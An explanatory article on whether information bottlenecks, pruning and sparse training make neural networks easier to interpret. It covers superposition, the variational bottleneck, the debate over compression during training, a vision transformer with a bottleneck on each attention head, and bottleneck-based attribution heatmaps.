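# Information bottlenecks and network pruning as ways to make neural networks interpretable

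## Why a network with fewer connections or less internal communication might be easier to understand

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with access to a trained network can read those numbers, but nobody can tell from them how the network arrives at its answers. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work this out in detail, and most of its methods analyse a finished network as it is. Information bottlenecks and pruning make the network simpler first. An information bottleneck limits how much information one part of the network can pass to another. Pruning removes weights or whole units from a trained network, and sparse training gets a similar result by holding most connections at zero while the network learns. The hope is that people can follow what remains. There are decent reasons for that hope, but also a serious reason to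 expect the opposite.

### The parts of a network

A network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each made up of units, or neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which varies with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. Ordinary networks are dense, meaning that nearly all their weights are nonzero.

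Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it. Attention layers consist of attention heads, which move information between tokens. For example, a head might carry the type of an opening quotation mark forward to the place where the string has to close. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers contain the neurons and process each token separately. Image transformers work the same way, with patches of a picture instead of tokens.

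A circuit is a subset of a network's units (nodes) and connections (edges) that researchers say carries out one behaviour. Researchers choose how finely to divide the network into nodes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) divides it very finely. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one point at which a layer reads or writes a single channel of the residual stream, and an edge is one nonzero weight. By that count, the simplest MLP circuit, a neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges. Other researchers treat a whole attention head as one node, so circuit sizes from different papers often can't be compared.

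### Superposition

Reading a circuit would be fairly easy if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron would fire only for the colour red and another only for a dog's snout. Some neurons in real image classifiers come close to this, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Most neurons in those models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts.

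The best-known explanation is superposition. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". According to the superposition hypothesis, the network stores each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and stores more features than the layer has dimensions. For example, the activations of a two-neuron layer lie in a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of the others.

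In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the case of three features in a plane. Each feature is an arrow of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two. An input is stored as the sum of the arrows for the features present, each scaled by its feature's strength. A feature is read back by projecting this sum onto its arrow. Projecting an arrow onto itself gives 1, and projecting it onto either of the others gives the cosine of 120 degrees, or −0.5. The reading for a feature is therefore its own strength minus half the combined strength of the other active features. A ReLU then sets negative readings to zero.

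| Features present, each at strength 1 | Readings for A, B and C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the recovery is exact. When two are present, both are recovered at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the layer's state is identical to its state on an empty input, so no later processing can tell the two inputs apart. The two neurons are the horizontal and vertical axes of the plane, and at least one of them responds to more than one feature, however the arrows are rotated.

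This scheme works better for the network the less often features coincide. Suppose each of the three is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more then coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000, or roughly 1% of the inputs where any of them appears, so the network gains a third feature with almost no drawback. If each were present half the time, two or more would coincide on half of all inputs, and the scheme would work poorly.

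Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important in one dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. From this they conjectured that the networks people use in practice are noisy imitations of much larger, sparser networks in which every feature has its own neuron. They said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, where nobody has a list of the true features to check against.

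Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two features are stored at right angles, one per neuron, and the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, although the features are still at right angles and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Lecomte and others in which random starting weights put several features on the same neuron and training kept them there, even though the layer had room to give every feature its own dimension.

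### The argument for constraint

If a dense network is a compressed imitation of a large sparse one, an obvious idea is to train the sparse one directly. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the work by Gao and colleagues, describes this research bet as training a network with many more neurons than a dense one, but only a few dozen connections per neuron instead of thousands.

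One reason is that a network with fewer connections has fewer paths to trace. If every neuron connects to 1,000 neurons in the next layer, a billion three-step paths start at each neuron. With ten connections per neuron, there are a thousand. A thousand paths is still a lot to check by hand, but a person could do it with some software, and many of the paths will not matter for the behaviour being studied.

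Having fewer connections may also lead a network to represent each concept with fewer units. In a dense network, there is no penalty for spreading a concept thinly over hundreds of units, because every later neuron can read from all of them. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) notes that nothing pushes a circuit to stay within a particular set of neurons unless training explicitly adds such a pressure. A tight limit on the number of weights is one way to add it. Gao and colleagues argue that when a neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, spreading a concept over many channels, or using more neurons for it than necessary, uses up scarce weights. The limit would help with the rotated features above as well as with superposition, since each neuron in the rotated version needs two incoming weights where the unrotated version needs one.

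The argument for limiting communication is a little different, and the head that carries the type of a quotation mark forward illustrates it again. To close the string correctly, the model needs one bit from the earlier text, which is whether the mark was single or double. A dense model's head may pass along much more, such as the position of the mark or the topic of the passage, and anyone studying it has to work out which part matters. If training penalizes the model for every bit it passes, it should remove the bits that don't improve the model's predictions. The rest of the model then depends on a short message, which ought to be easier to decode.

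Limiting how much information a network passes on does not determine how the network lays that information out. Rotating a pair of features, so that each neuron carries a mixture of both, leaves the number of bits unchanged. An investigator can therefore learn from a bottleneck that a component passes on very little information, and still find that information spread over every neuron in the layer. Some further pressure has to align the information with individual neurons, or the investigator has to find the right directions afterwards.

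### The argument against

A sceptic could argue from the theory of superposition that restricting a network makes it harder to understand. If networks represent several features in one unit because they have limited capacity, then reducing that capacity should make them combine even more features in each unit.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that features in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues interfere little when the layer is nearly as wide as the number of features, but substantially when it is much narrower. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) found something similar in a small language model trained on children's stories. They started with a wide layer of neurons that mostly had clear meanings, trained a compressed, dense version to imitate it, and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original neurons.

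But a narrower layer can also simply lose features, and it makes a difference which of the two happens. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, give the clearest account of the choice. They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension it gets to itself. If *w*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, then

*C*ᵢ = (*w*ᵢ · *w*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)²

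where the sum runs over all features, *i* included. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each arrow in the 120-degree example has 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, and the three together use up the two dimensions of the plane. The total can never exceed the width of the layer, so width is a budget. In the simple model that Scherlis and colleagues solved, the best way to spend it is to give the most important features a full dimension, let those of middling importance share, and ignore the least important altogether.

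Sharing a dimension helps only if the features are rare enough. In their model, this depends on kurtosis, a measure of how much of a quantity's variation comes from occasional large values. When the kurtosis is 3 (the figure for a bell curve) or lower, every feature gets a whole dimension or nothing, and narrowing the layer just deletes features. Above 3, sharing becomes worthwhile for the middle group. Many of the things a language model represents, such as a particular minor public figure, come up very rarely, so sharing seems more likely there. The threshold of 3 comes from one toy model and can't be assumed to hold for real networks.

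In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) set out three hypotheses about how pruning affects interpretability. It might help by removing superfluous weights that obscure a simpler function. It might do harm, because a network with fewer weights must compress its concepts into forms that people can't recognise. Or it might make no difference until the network starts to lose accuracy, which their results supported. However, they removed individual weights and not whole neurons, so the network still had as many units to spread its concepts over, which weakens the case against pruning as an aid to interpretability.

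### Fewer of what?

Specifying what a method reduces resolves much of the disagreement. "Sparse", "small" and "compressed" can each refer to the number of nonzero weights, the number of units active on a given input, the number of dimensions in a layer, or the number of bits that pass through it. Reducing one of these does not necessarily reduce the others, and sometimes increases them.

People often confuse the number of weights in a network with the number of dimensions. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) keeps the number of nonzero weights fixed and spreads them over more neurons, which reduces the overlap between features and makes the neurons more selective. Gao and colleagues found that when they enlarged a model without changing its number of nonzero weights, it predicted text better and its circuits shrank. A network can thus have few weights and many units, and the packing argument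 is mainly an argument against having few units. It also has some relevance to weights, since some theoretical work suggests that features compete for connections as well as for neurons. Which weights remain also matters. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that removing neurons that duplicated others in their layer left a small network with visibly cleaner structure, and that other pruning methods did not produce this at the same number of parameters.

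The number of active units is separate from the number of nonzero weights. In the main model of Korznikov and colleagues, each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight may be active at each token, but the weights attached to those neurons are dense. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, but up to one activation in four can be. Someone tracing a single input through a network benefits mostly from having few active units, while someone who wants to know what the network could do on any input benefits more from having few weights, because the connections are the same for every input.

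Bits are the least intuitive of the four, because the number of dimensions tells us almost nothing about them. A single activation with unlimited precision could in principle encode a whole book, and only noise or rounding limits how much it can carry. If every activation lies between −*R* and *R*, and later layers can distinguish values only when they are at least δ apart, then a layer of *m* units can carry at most *m* log₂(1 + 2*R*/δ) bits. With *R* = 1 and δ = 0.01, one unit can take 201 distinguishable values and can carry about 7.7 bits, nearly as much as eight units that can only be on or off. The eight units are probably much easier to understand if each has a separate meaning. So a layer can become narrower without passing on less information, and an information bottleneck can reduce the information a layer passes on without changing its width or any of its weights.

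"Interpretable" is just as loose a word, and researchers have measured it in at least four ways. Frankle and Bau counted the units whose activity matches a concept that people had labelled in a set of images. Korznikov and colleagues scored how well a short written description of a neuron predicts when it will be active. Gao and colleagues counted the edges in the smallest circuit that can still do a given task. A fourth measure, applied to single weights, is whether someone who knows what two connected units respond to can explain the connection between them. A network can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, each neuron may have a clear description while the connections between neurons remain impossible to follow.

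## Limiting the information passed inside a network while it is trained

Penalizing each bit that one part of a network passes to another requires a way to count the bits, and the standard measure is mutual information. Mutual information has no useful value in an ordinary network, so people who train networks with bottlenecks first add noise, which limits how much information one part can pass to another.

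### Mutual information and the bottleneck objective

The entropy of a variable *X*, written *H*(*X*), is the average uncertainty about its value. A quotation mark that is single half the time and double half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between *X* and a message *T* is the amount by which the message reduces that uncertainty:

*I*(*X*;*T*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*T*)

where *H*(*X*|*T*) is the uncertainty left for someone who has seen the message. A message that always reports the mark correctly carries 1 bit about it. One that is wrong a tenth of the time carries 0.53 bits, and one that is wrong half the time carries nothing. Researchers who use natural logarithms get the answer in nats, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

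Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, used this quantity to define which information in a signal is worth keeping. One of their examples is speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the recording, so someone who only wants the words can discard nearly all of the sound, while someone who wants to identify the speaker has to keep different parts of it. Relevance therefore depends on a second variable *Y*, such as the words or the speaker's name. The best summary *T* of the signal *X* is the one that minimizes

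*I*(*T*;*X*) − β *I*(*T*;*Y*)

The first term is the size of the summary and the second is its usefulness. When β is 0, every signal gets the same summary. As β grows, the summary becomes more detailed.

Papers on neural networks usually put β on the first term instead, so that a larger β means a tighter bottleneck. If β is 0.1, keeping a bit about the input lowers the loss only if it adds more than 0.1 bits about the target. The attention head that carries the type of a quotation mark forward would therefore drop three bits about the topic of the passage, because keeping them would add 0.3 to the loss without improving the prediction.

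Tishby and colleagues also gave an algorithm for finding the best summary, but it needs the full joint distribution of *X* and *Y*, which nobody has for photographs or text.

### The dispute over compression during training

In a deterministic network with continuous activations, two different inputs almost always produce activations that differ at least slightly. Someone who could read the activations with unlimited precision could therefore identify the input. If the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite. If they come from a finite dataset, it equals the entropy of the dataset. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, that is 8.3 nats (12 bits), whether the layer is trained or has random weights.

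In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks on 4,096 input patterns and measured how much information the activations carried about the input. The activation function was tanh, which squeezes every sum into the range from −1 to 1. To get a finite number, they divided this range into 30 bins and treated activations in the same bin as identical. The information rose early in training and then declined slowly for most of the run. They attributed the decline, which they called compression, to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent (the usual training method, which updates the weights on small random batches of data). They also believed that compression largely explained the absence of overfitting. If this were right, ordinary training would already discard irrelevant information, and there would be less need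 to add a bottleneck.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the decline in estimated information with tanh, but it disappeared when they replaced tanh with the ReLU. Using a model with a single hidden neuron, they traced the decline to the bins used to make the estimate. While the neuron's incoming weight is moderate, its activations spread over many of the 30 bins, and the estimate can approach its maximum of log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. As training makes the weight very large, tanh pushes nearly every activation close to −1 or 1, so nearly all of them fall into two bins and the estimate drops to about 1 bit. The ReLU has no upper limit, so its activations keep spreading out.

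Saxe and colleagues saw the same decline when they trained tanh networks on the whole dataset at once, which removes the randomness supposed to cause it. Some of their networks performed well on new data without compressing, and others compressed while overfitting. Part of the original intuition held in a linear network given 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, where the information about the irrelevant inputs eventually fell, although the total information rose.

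Bin size alone can change the estimates. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed that the estimates from the original network converge to 8.3 nats as the bins shrink. With wide bins, the estimate tracks how tightly the inputs of one class cluster together, which is a real effect but concerns distances between activations. In *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, Geiger (2020) reviewed 20 studies and found the evidence for a causal link between compression and good performance on new data weaker than the evidence against one. He also warned that results from different estimators can't be compared, even when the axes have the same labels.

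The critics seem clearly right that the number of bits measured in a noiseless network depends mostly on the bins or noise the analyst assumes. Noise that is part of the network avoids this problem, because the later layers actually receive the noisy values. Small amounts of noise need not add many errors. Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to every hidden neuron of a network that reads handwritten digits. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the network made about 50 errors, the same as without noise. At 0.2 it made 86, and at 0.5 about 2,200. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) also lists noise on the weights, a different objective and a different measure of information as remedies.

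### The variational bottleneck

The standard way to train with a bottleneck comes from Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*. They split a network into an encoder, which turns an input *x* into a code *z*, and a decoder, which predicts the target *y* from *z*. For each dimension of the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The network then draws a random number ε from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and passes on

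*z* = μ + σε

The decoder never receives μ itself. Ordinary gradient methods can still adjust μ and σ because the randomness comes from ε, which doesn't depend on the weights.

The network now has a meaningful *I*(*Z*;*X*), but computing it is still too hard. It equals the average KL divergence between the code distribution for one input, *p*(*z*|*x*), and the distribution of codes over all inputs, *p*(*z*). Nobody can easily calculate *p*(*z*), so Alemi and colleagues replaced it with a fixed distribution *r*(*z*), a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. This replacement, the prior, changes the answer by a known kind of error:

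average KL(*p*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *r*(*z*)) = *I*(*Z*;*X*) + KL(*p*(*z*) ‖ *r*(*z*))

KL divergence is never negative, so the left side is at least as large as the true information. Keeping the left side small therefore keeps the information small.

The usefulness of the code needs a bound in the other direction. If *q*(*y*|*z*) is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct target, then

*I*(*Z*;*Y*) ≥ *H*(*Y*) + average log *q*(*y*|*z*)

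*H*(*Y*) depends only on the data, so training can ignore it. What remains is the negative of the cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers ordinarily minimize. The complete training loss is therefore

cross-entropy + β × average KL(*p*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *r*(*z*))

For one dimension of the code, the KL penalty in nats is ½(μ² + σ² − 1) − ln σ. The penalty is large if the message's mean μ is far from 0 or its standard deviation σ is much smaller than the prior's.

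| Mean | Standard deviation | Cost in nats | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.31 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3.81 | 5.49 |

In the last row, 2 nats come from the position of the mean and 1.81 from the narrow spread. The decoder can easily distinguish this message from pure noise. With a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.9, a sample looks almost the same as one from the prior, so the message adds almost nothing to the information penalty and is almost useless to the decoder.

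These penalties are upper bounds on the information sent and can be well above the actual amount. If the encoder produced a mean of 2 and a deviation of 0.1 for every input, the penalty would be 3.81 nats per message, but the messages would convey nothing because they would not depend on the input. If the encoder instead uses means of 1 and −1 to answer a yes-or-no question, a deviation of 0.1 gives a penalty of 3.33 bits for one bit of information. Training pushes the encoder towards a wider deviation, such as 0.5, which reduces the penalty to 1.18 bits while the message still conveys about 0.9 bits.

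Alemi and colleagues wanted better performance on new data and resistance to tampered inputs, and didn't test whether people could understand the code. On handwritten digits, their network with a 256-dimensional code had an error rate of 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for the same architecture without a bottleneck. The best results came when the penalty was between about 10 and 100 bits per image. The error rate rose steeply once the information fell below log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, the minimum needed to identify one of ten digits.

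### Where to put the bottleneck and how tight to make it

A bottleneck in the middle of a classifier can show how many bits about an image the classifier needs, but not which bits they are or where they came from. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information*, make this objection to the ordinary information bottleneck because its code can be "any black-box function of the input". They put a separate bottleneck on each input feature, which shows where the information enters. Bottlenecks on attention heads show what information passes between parts of a transformer. In both cases, the penalty applies only to paths with a bottleneck, so information can travel freely along any other path.

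Choosing β mostly means trying many values. In the exact objective, any β above 1 should close a channel completely, because a message can't carry more information about the target than about the input. In practice, the threshold varies widely. Alemi and colleagues saw the error jump at a β of about 0.01 with their 256-dimensional code, but a two-dimensional code still predicted well at 0.1. A later vision transformer kept one attention head open at a β of 10. The threshold probably depends on how loose the bound is and on whether the software sums or averages the penalty over image patches. The amount of information passed at each β is therefore a better basis for comparison than β itself.

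If β is too low, the encoder shrinks σ towards 0 and the network becomes almost deterministic again. If β is too high, the code collapses onto the prior. One can train a separate network for each value in between, which takes a lot of computation but gives a fully trained network at each setting. Murphy and Bassett instead use a single training run. They start with β near 0, so the network can learn the task without obstruction, and then raise it until no information gets through.

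Ordering the resulting networks from the tightest bottleneck to the loosest shows which channels open first. These should be the ones that improve the prediction most per nat. A channel that stays closed may still contain useful information, because when two features carry nearly the same information, adding the second improves the prediction little.

### One bottleneck for each input feature

In Murphy and Bassett's distributed information bottleneck, each feature has its own small encoder, which turns it into a noisy code without using the other features. Another network combines the codes to make the prediction. The loss includes the sum of the codes' KL penalties, multiplied by β. The combining network can be as complicated as necessary, so the method doesn't require the features to have simple, separate effects.

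In the clearest example, a network predicts how many bicycles people rent from a city scheme, given 12 facts about the date, time and weather. When the network was limited to about 2 bits in total, most of the information it used was about the hour, which it divided into commuting times, the middle of the night and everything else. It partly distinguished hot from cold, but did not use the season or whether it was a working day. With 4 bits, it also used whether it was a working day and separated the morning commute from the evening one. With 8 and 16 bits, it used nearly all the information in the hour and distinguished winter from the warmer seasons.

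Murphy and Bassett compared the noisy codes for every pair of values of a feature to see what a code preserves. For example, if the codes for 3 a.m. and 4 a.m. overlap completely, the prediction can't depend on which of the two it was. This shows fairly directly what the model distinguishes, and it is exact for that model because the bottleneck is part of it.

The method also predicted well on the bicycle data. Its typical error was 38.0 rentals, compared with 99.9 for a neural additive model, a common interpretable method that adds up a separate effect for each feature. An unrestricted model of another kind did slightly better, at 36.2. On some other datasets, the bottlenecked network's accuracy was middling.

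However, knowing that the model distinguishes morning from evening doesn't reveal what it does with the distinction. The additive model shows how much each hour raises or lowers the forecast, whereas in the bottlenecked model this effect is hidden inside the combining network. Murphy and Bassett admit this and warn that people may read too much into the codes. The encoder can use one bit to answer a single yes-or-no question, but it can also use it to make many values partly distinguishable from one another. In their bicycle model, the code for the day of the week mainly separated weekends from weekdays, but some weekdays were easier to tell apart than others.

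### A vision transformer with 36 bottlenecks

The messages inside a transformer are a harder test than input features such as the hour, because they don't already have meanings. In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) trained a small vision transformer, with 12 layers and three attention heads per layer, to sort photographs from the ImageNet-100 dataset into 100 classes. He put a bottleneck after each of the 36 heads, just before the head adds its output to the residual stream. For each patch of the image, an encoder turned the head's output into a noisy Gaussian code, and a decoder turned the code back into an update for that patch. He left the rest of the attention calculation unchanged.

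Attention is the only way for patches to exchange information before the network pools them at the end, so Murphy could restrict all of this communication without limiting what the network does within a patch. When all of it is blocked, the network classifies each patch on its own and averages the results. A version with no attention layers reached 69.2% accuracy and the unmodified transformer reached 78.2%, so communication between patches added only 9 percentage points on this task.

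The first few points of accuracy required little communication. A penalty of about one nat for every ten patches raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points, and about one nat per patch added roughly 2 more. Over much of the range, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the penalty, so each further point required multiplying communication by the same factor.

Murphy counted a head as active if its penalty exceeded 0.01 nats on at least one patch in the validation images. One head was active at β = 10, four at β = 4, 14 at β = 1, and all 36 at β = 0.01. In the tightest network, 99% of patches received an update with a penalty below 0.5 nats. The active heads in the tighter networks often used only one or two dimensions of their codes, which made their messages unusually easy to study. With one dimension, each patch receives a single positive or negative number.

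The only active head at a β of 10 was in the last layer, and it appeared to mark patches that belonged to a repeated pattern. Murphy got this idea from looking at patches whose messages carried especially large amounts of information and at the places the head attended to. He then tested it on 1,024 patches by pasting 4, 16 and 64 copies of each elsewhere in the same image. The head's message shifted further as the number of copies rose. One of the four heads in the β = 4 network behaved the same way, but another didn't respond systematically, which makes the test more convincing because it shows that pasting copies doesn't simply disturb every head.

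The finding also held across training runs. Murphy trained three networks at a β of 10 from different random starting weights, and each had an active head that seemed to detect repetition. He compared how these heads sorted patches and found high agreement on a scale from 0 (no shared information) to 1 (identical sorting).

Murphy concludes that restricting information during training makes models "intrinsically more interpretable". His measurements support part of this. The more restricted networks have fewer active heads and smaller messages, and the copy-and-paste test backs up his explanation of one message. But he didn't test whether people could explain heads from the restricted networks better than heads from the unrestricted ones, and he didn't score the quality of explanations automatically. His interpretation of the repetition message rests on selected images and one intervention,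 which shows what changes the message but not how the message changes the final classification.

It is also unclear how far the explanation extends to more capable networks. Heads in the β = 4 and β = 1 networks shared some information with the original repetition head, though less than heads from the other β = 10 runs did. When Murphy compared the four active heads at β = 4 with the 14 at β = 1, he found few strong matches. He presents the restricted networks as a laboratory for studying how communication develops, and acknowledges that they are far from performing like an ordinary transformer. That seems fair, because the experiment explains one simple message well, but in a network that communicates very little.

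### Collapsed channels, lost accuracy and unreadable codes

A channel has collapsed when its code has a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1 for every input. The penalty is then almost zero, and the decoder receives only noise. Researchers often want this. At a β of 10, 35 of Murphy's 36 heads were effectively inactive, which left one to study. Collapse is a failure if the channel would have been useful but closed too early in training. The penalty is the same in both cases, but researchers can distinguish them by retraining with other starting weights, or with a β that starts near 0 and rises slowly. If the channel opens and accuracy improves at the same final β, the first collapse was a training failure.

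Lost accuracy is easier to detect, but the comparison has to be with an unmodified network. Murphy's networks with β set to 0 had no penalty, yet they were up to about one percentage point less accurate than the ordinary transformer, so the extra encoders and decoders seem to reduce accuracy slightly. Comparing a tight bottleneck only with a loose one would miss this loss. The larger problem is that the easiest networks to study are also the least accurate, so an explanation of one of them may leave out what makes the other network more accurate. Adding noise to a finished network avoids retraining it, but Murphy points out that the network then runs under conditions that weren't present in training.

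A code can be very small and still make no sense to anyone. This is the most serious failure for interpretability, and it doesn't show up in either the penalty or the accuracy. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiment has 4,096 input patterns, so there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ ways to assign a yes or a no to every pattern. Under any of them, the answer carries at most one bit. Some correspond to simple rules, such as whether the first input is on, but the vast majority look like random lists. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby note that mutual information can't distinguish a simple function from a complicated one.

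Even simple information can end up mixed across the dimensions of the code, since rotating features leaves the number of bits unchanged. The KL penalty doesn't discourage this mixing either. Suppose one dimension records whether an image contains fur and another whether it was taken outdoors, each with means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The total penalty is 1.64 nats both before and after a rotation of 45 degrees, because the rotation changes neither the distance of the means from 0 nor the spread. As long as the decoder can undo the rotation, the training loss is the same for both versions, so training doesn't favor the readable one.

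Murphy avoided much of this difficulty because his tightest network had one active head that used one dimension, and a single dimension cannot be rotated. With 14 or 36 active heads, an investigator has to work out what each message means and how the messages combine. Bottlenecks on separate input features help in a different way, by fixing which feature each code describes. Naming the units of an internal layer after concepts takes this idea further, although the named units can also carry other information.

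## Measuring what a trained network needs by adding noise

Bottlenecks like Murphy's have to be in place during training, so they don't help someone who wants to understand an existing network. Retraining it with bottlenecks would produce a different network. The alternative is to keep the weights fixed, add noise to the activations, and measure how much noise each location can tolerate before the output gets worse. For example, a classifier doesn't need information about a tree in the background to recognise a monkey if it still does so when its activations for the tree are pure noise.

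*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a method called information bottleneck attribution. An attribution method scores each part of an input by its importance to the output, and for images the result is usually a heatmap. Most attribution methods use an arbitrary scale, but this one gives scores in bits.

### Replacing part of an activation with noise

Let *R* be one activation in a middle layer of an image classifier. Schulz and colleagues first measure its mean μ and standard deviation σ over many images. They then pass on

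*Z* = λ*R* + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is random noise from a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the activation goes through unchanged. At λ = 0, the later layers receive noise that has nothing to do with the image. The formula shrinks the signal as it adds noise because a trained network expects activations of a certain size, and noise on top of the full signal would make them too large.

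The penalty for passing the signal is the KL divergence used in the variational bottleneck, with the distribution of the noise as the prior. It is again an upper bound on the information. If *r* = (*R* − μ)/σ is the activation's distance from its mean in standard deviations, the penalty in nats is

−ln(1 − λ) + ½((1 − λ)² − 1) + ½λ²*r*²

For an activation with *r* = 2, keeping half the signal gives 0.69 − 0.38 + 0.50, or about 0.82 nats. Keeping a tenth gives 0.105 − 0.095 + 0.020, or 0.03 nats.

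| Share of signal kept (λ) | Penalty at *r* = 0, in nats | Penalty at *r* = 2, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 1.81 | 3.43 |
| 0.99 | 4.11 | 6.07 |

The penalty for keeping nine tenths of the signal is therefore over 100 times the penalty for keeping one tenth, and it grows without limit as λ approaches 1. An activation exactly at its mean also has a penalty, because a reliable signal that nothing unusual is happening is still information.

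### Learning how much signal to keep

The loss has the same form as before, cross-entropy + β × the total penalty, but the network's weights are fixed and only the λs change. In the per-sample version, Schulz and colleagues fit a separate set of λs, called a mask, to each image. Every λ starts at 0.993, so the activations are almost unchanged at first. They make ten copies of the image with different noise and take ten gradient steps. A λ falls where lowering it reduces β × the penalty by more than it raises the cross-entropy. They also blur the mask as they fit it, because some layers skip positions in the image, which would otherwise create a grid pattern in the mask.

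The heatmap shows the sum of the penalties of all the activations at each position, enlarged to the size of the image. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces get up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree gets almost none.

The total penalty adds up a term for each of the *k* activations in the layer, so Schulz and colleagues express β as a multiple of 1/*k*. At 10/*k*, the setting they preferred, the average penalty in ResNet-50 (a widely used image classifier) fell to about 4% of its starting value. At 1000/*k*, the mask discarded everything, which left a uniform heatmap and a probability of zero for the correct class.

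The readout version trains a second, small network to predict the mask from activations at several depths. This network needs a whole dataset for training, but afterwards it produces a heatmap for each new input without any fitting. Schulz and colleagues recommend the per-sample version, which scored better in their tests.

They also guarantee that the network does not need a region with a score of zero to classify the image correctly, but they acknowledge that it might still use the region when there is no noise. If a photograph shows two dogs and either would be enough, the mask may keep one and discard the other, so it would be wrong to conclude from the heatmap that the network ignored the second dog. The guarantee also concerns positions in a middle layer, where each activation already combines information from many neighbouring pixels, so the borders in the heatmap are only approximate.

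Evidence can also be spread across layers. In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that a bottleneck in a single layer misses some of this evidence, so they share one set of damping values between several layers. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) applies the original formula to video.

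### The tests from 2020

Schulz and colleagues compared their heatmaps with ten alternatives on ResNet-50 and an older classifier, VGG-16. In the first test, they divided each image into tiles and blanked them out one at a time, once from most to least important and once in reverse. With a good heatmap, the network's confidence falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, and the score is the area between the two confidence curves. Another test used 11,849 images in which a box around the labelled object covers less than a third of the picture. If the box contains *n* pixels, the score is the share of the *n* highest-rated pixels that lie inside it.

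| Method | Tiles, ResNet-50 | Tiles, VGG-16 | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-sample bottleneck | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| Readout bottleneck | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.484 | 0.437 |
| Guided Grad-CAM, a gradient method | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Random scores | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

These scores are for tiles 8 pixels wide. With 14-pixel tiles on ResNet-50, Guided Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, at 0.577 to 0.571. Schulz and colleagues' method has only a small advantage on this test, and they tuned it on the test while running the other methods with recommended settings.

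The advantage on the box test is much larger, but that test measures whether the heatmap covers what a person labelled. If a classifier recognised locomotives by the tracks beneath them, an accurate heatmap would highlight the tracks and get a low score.

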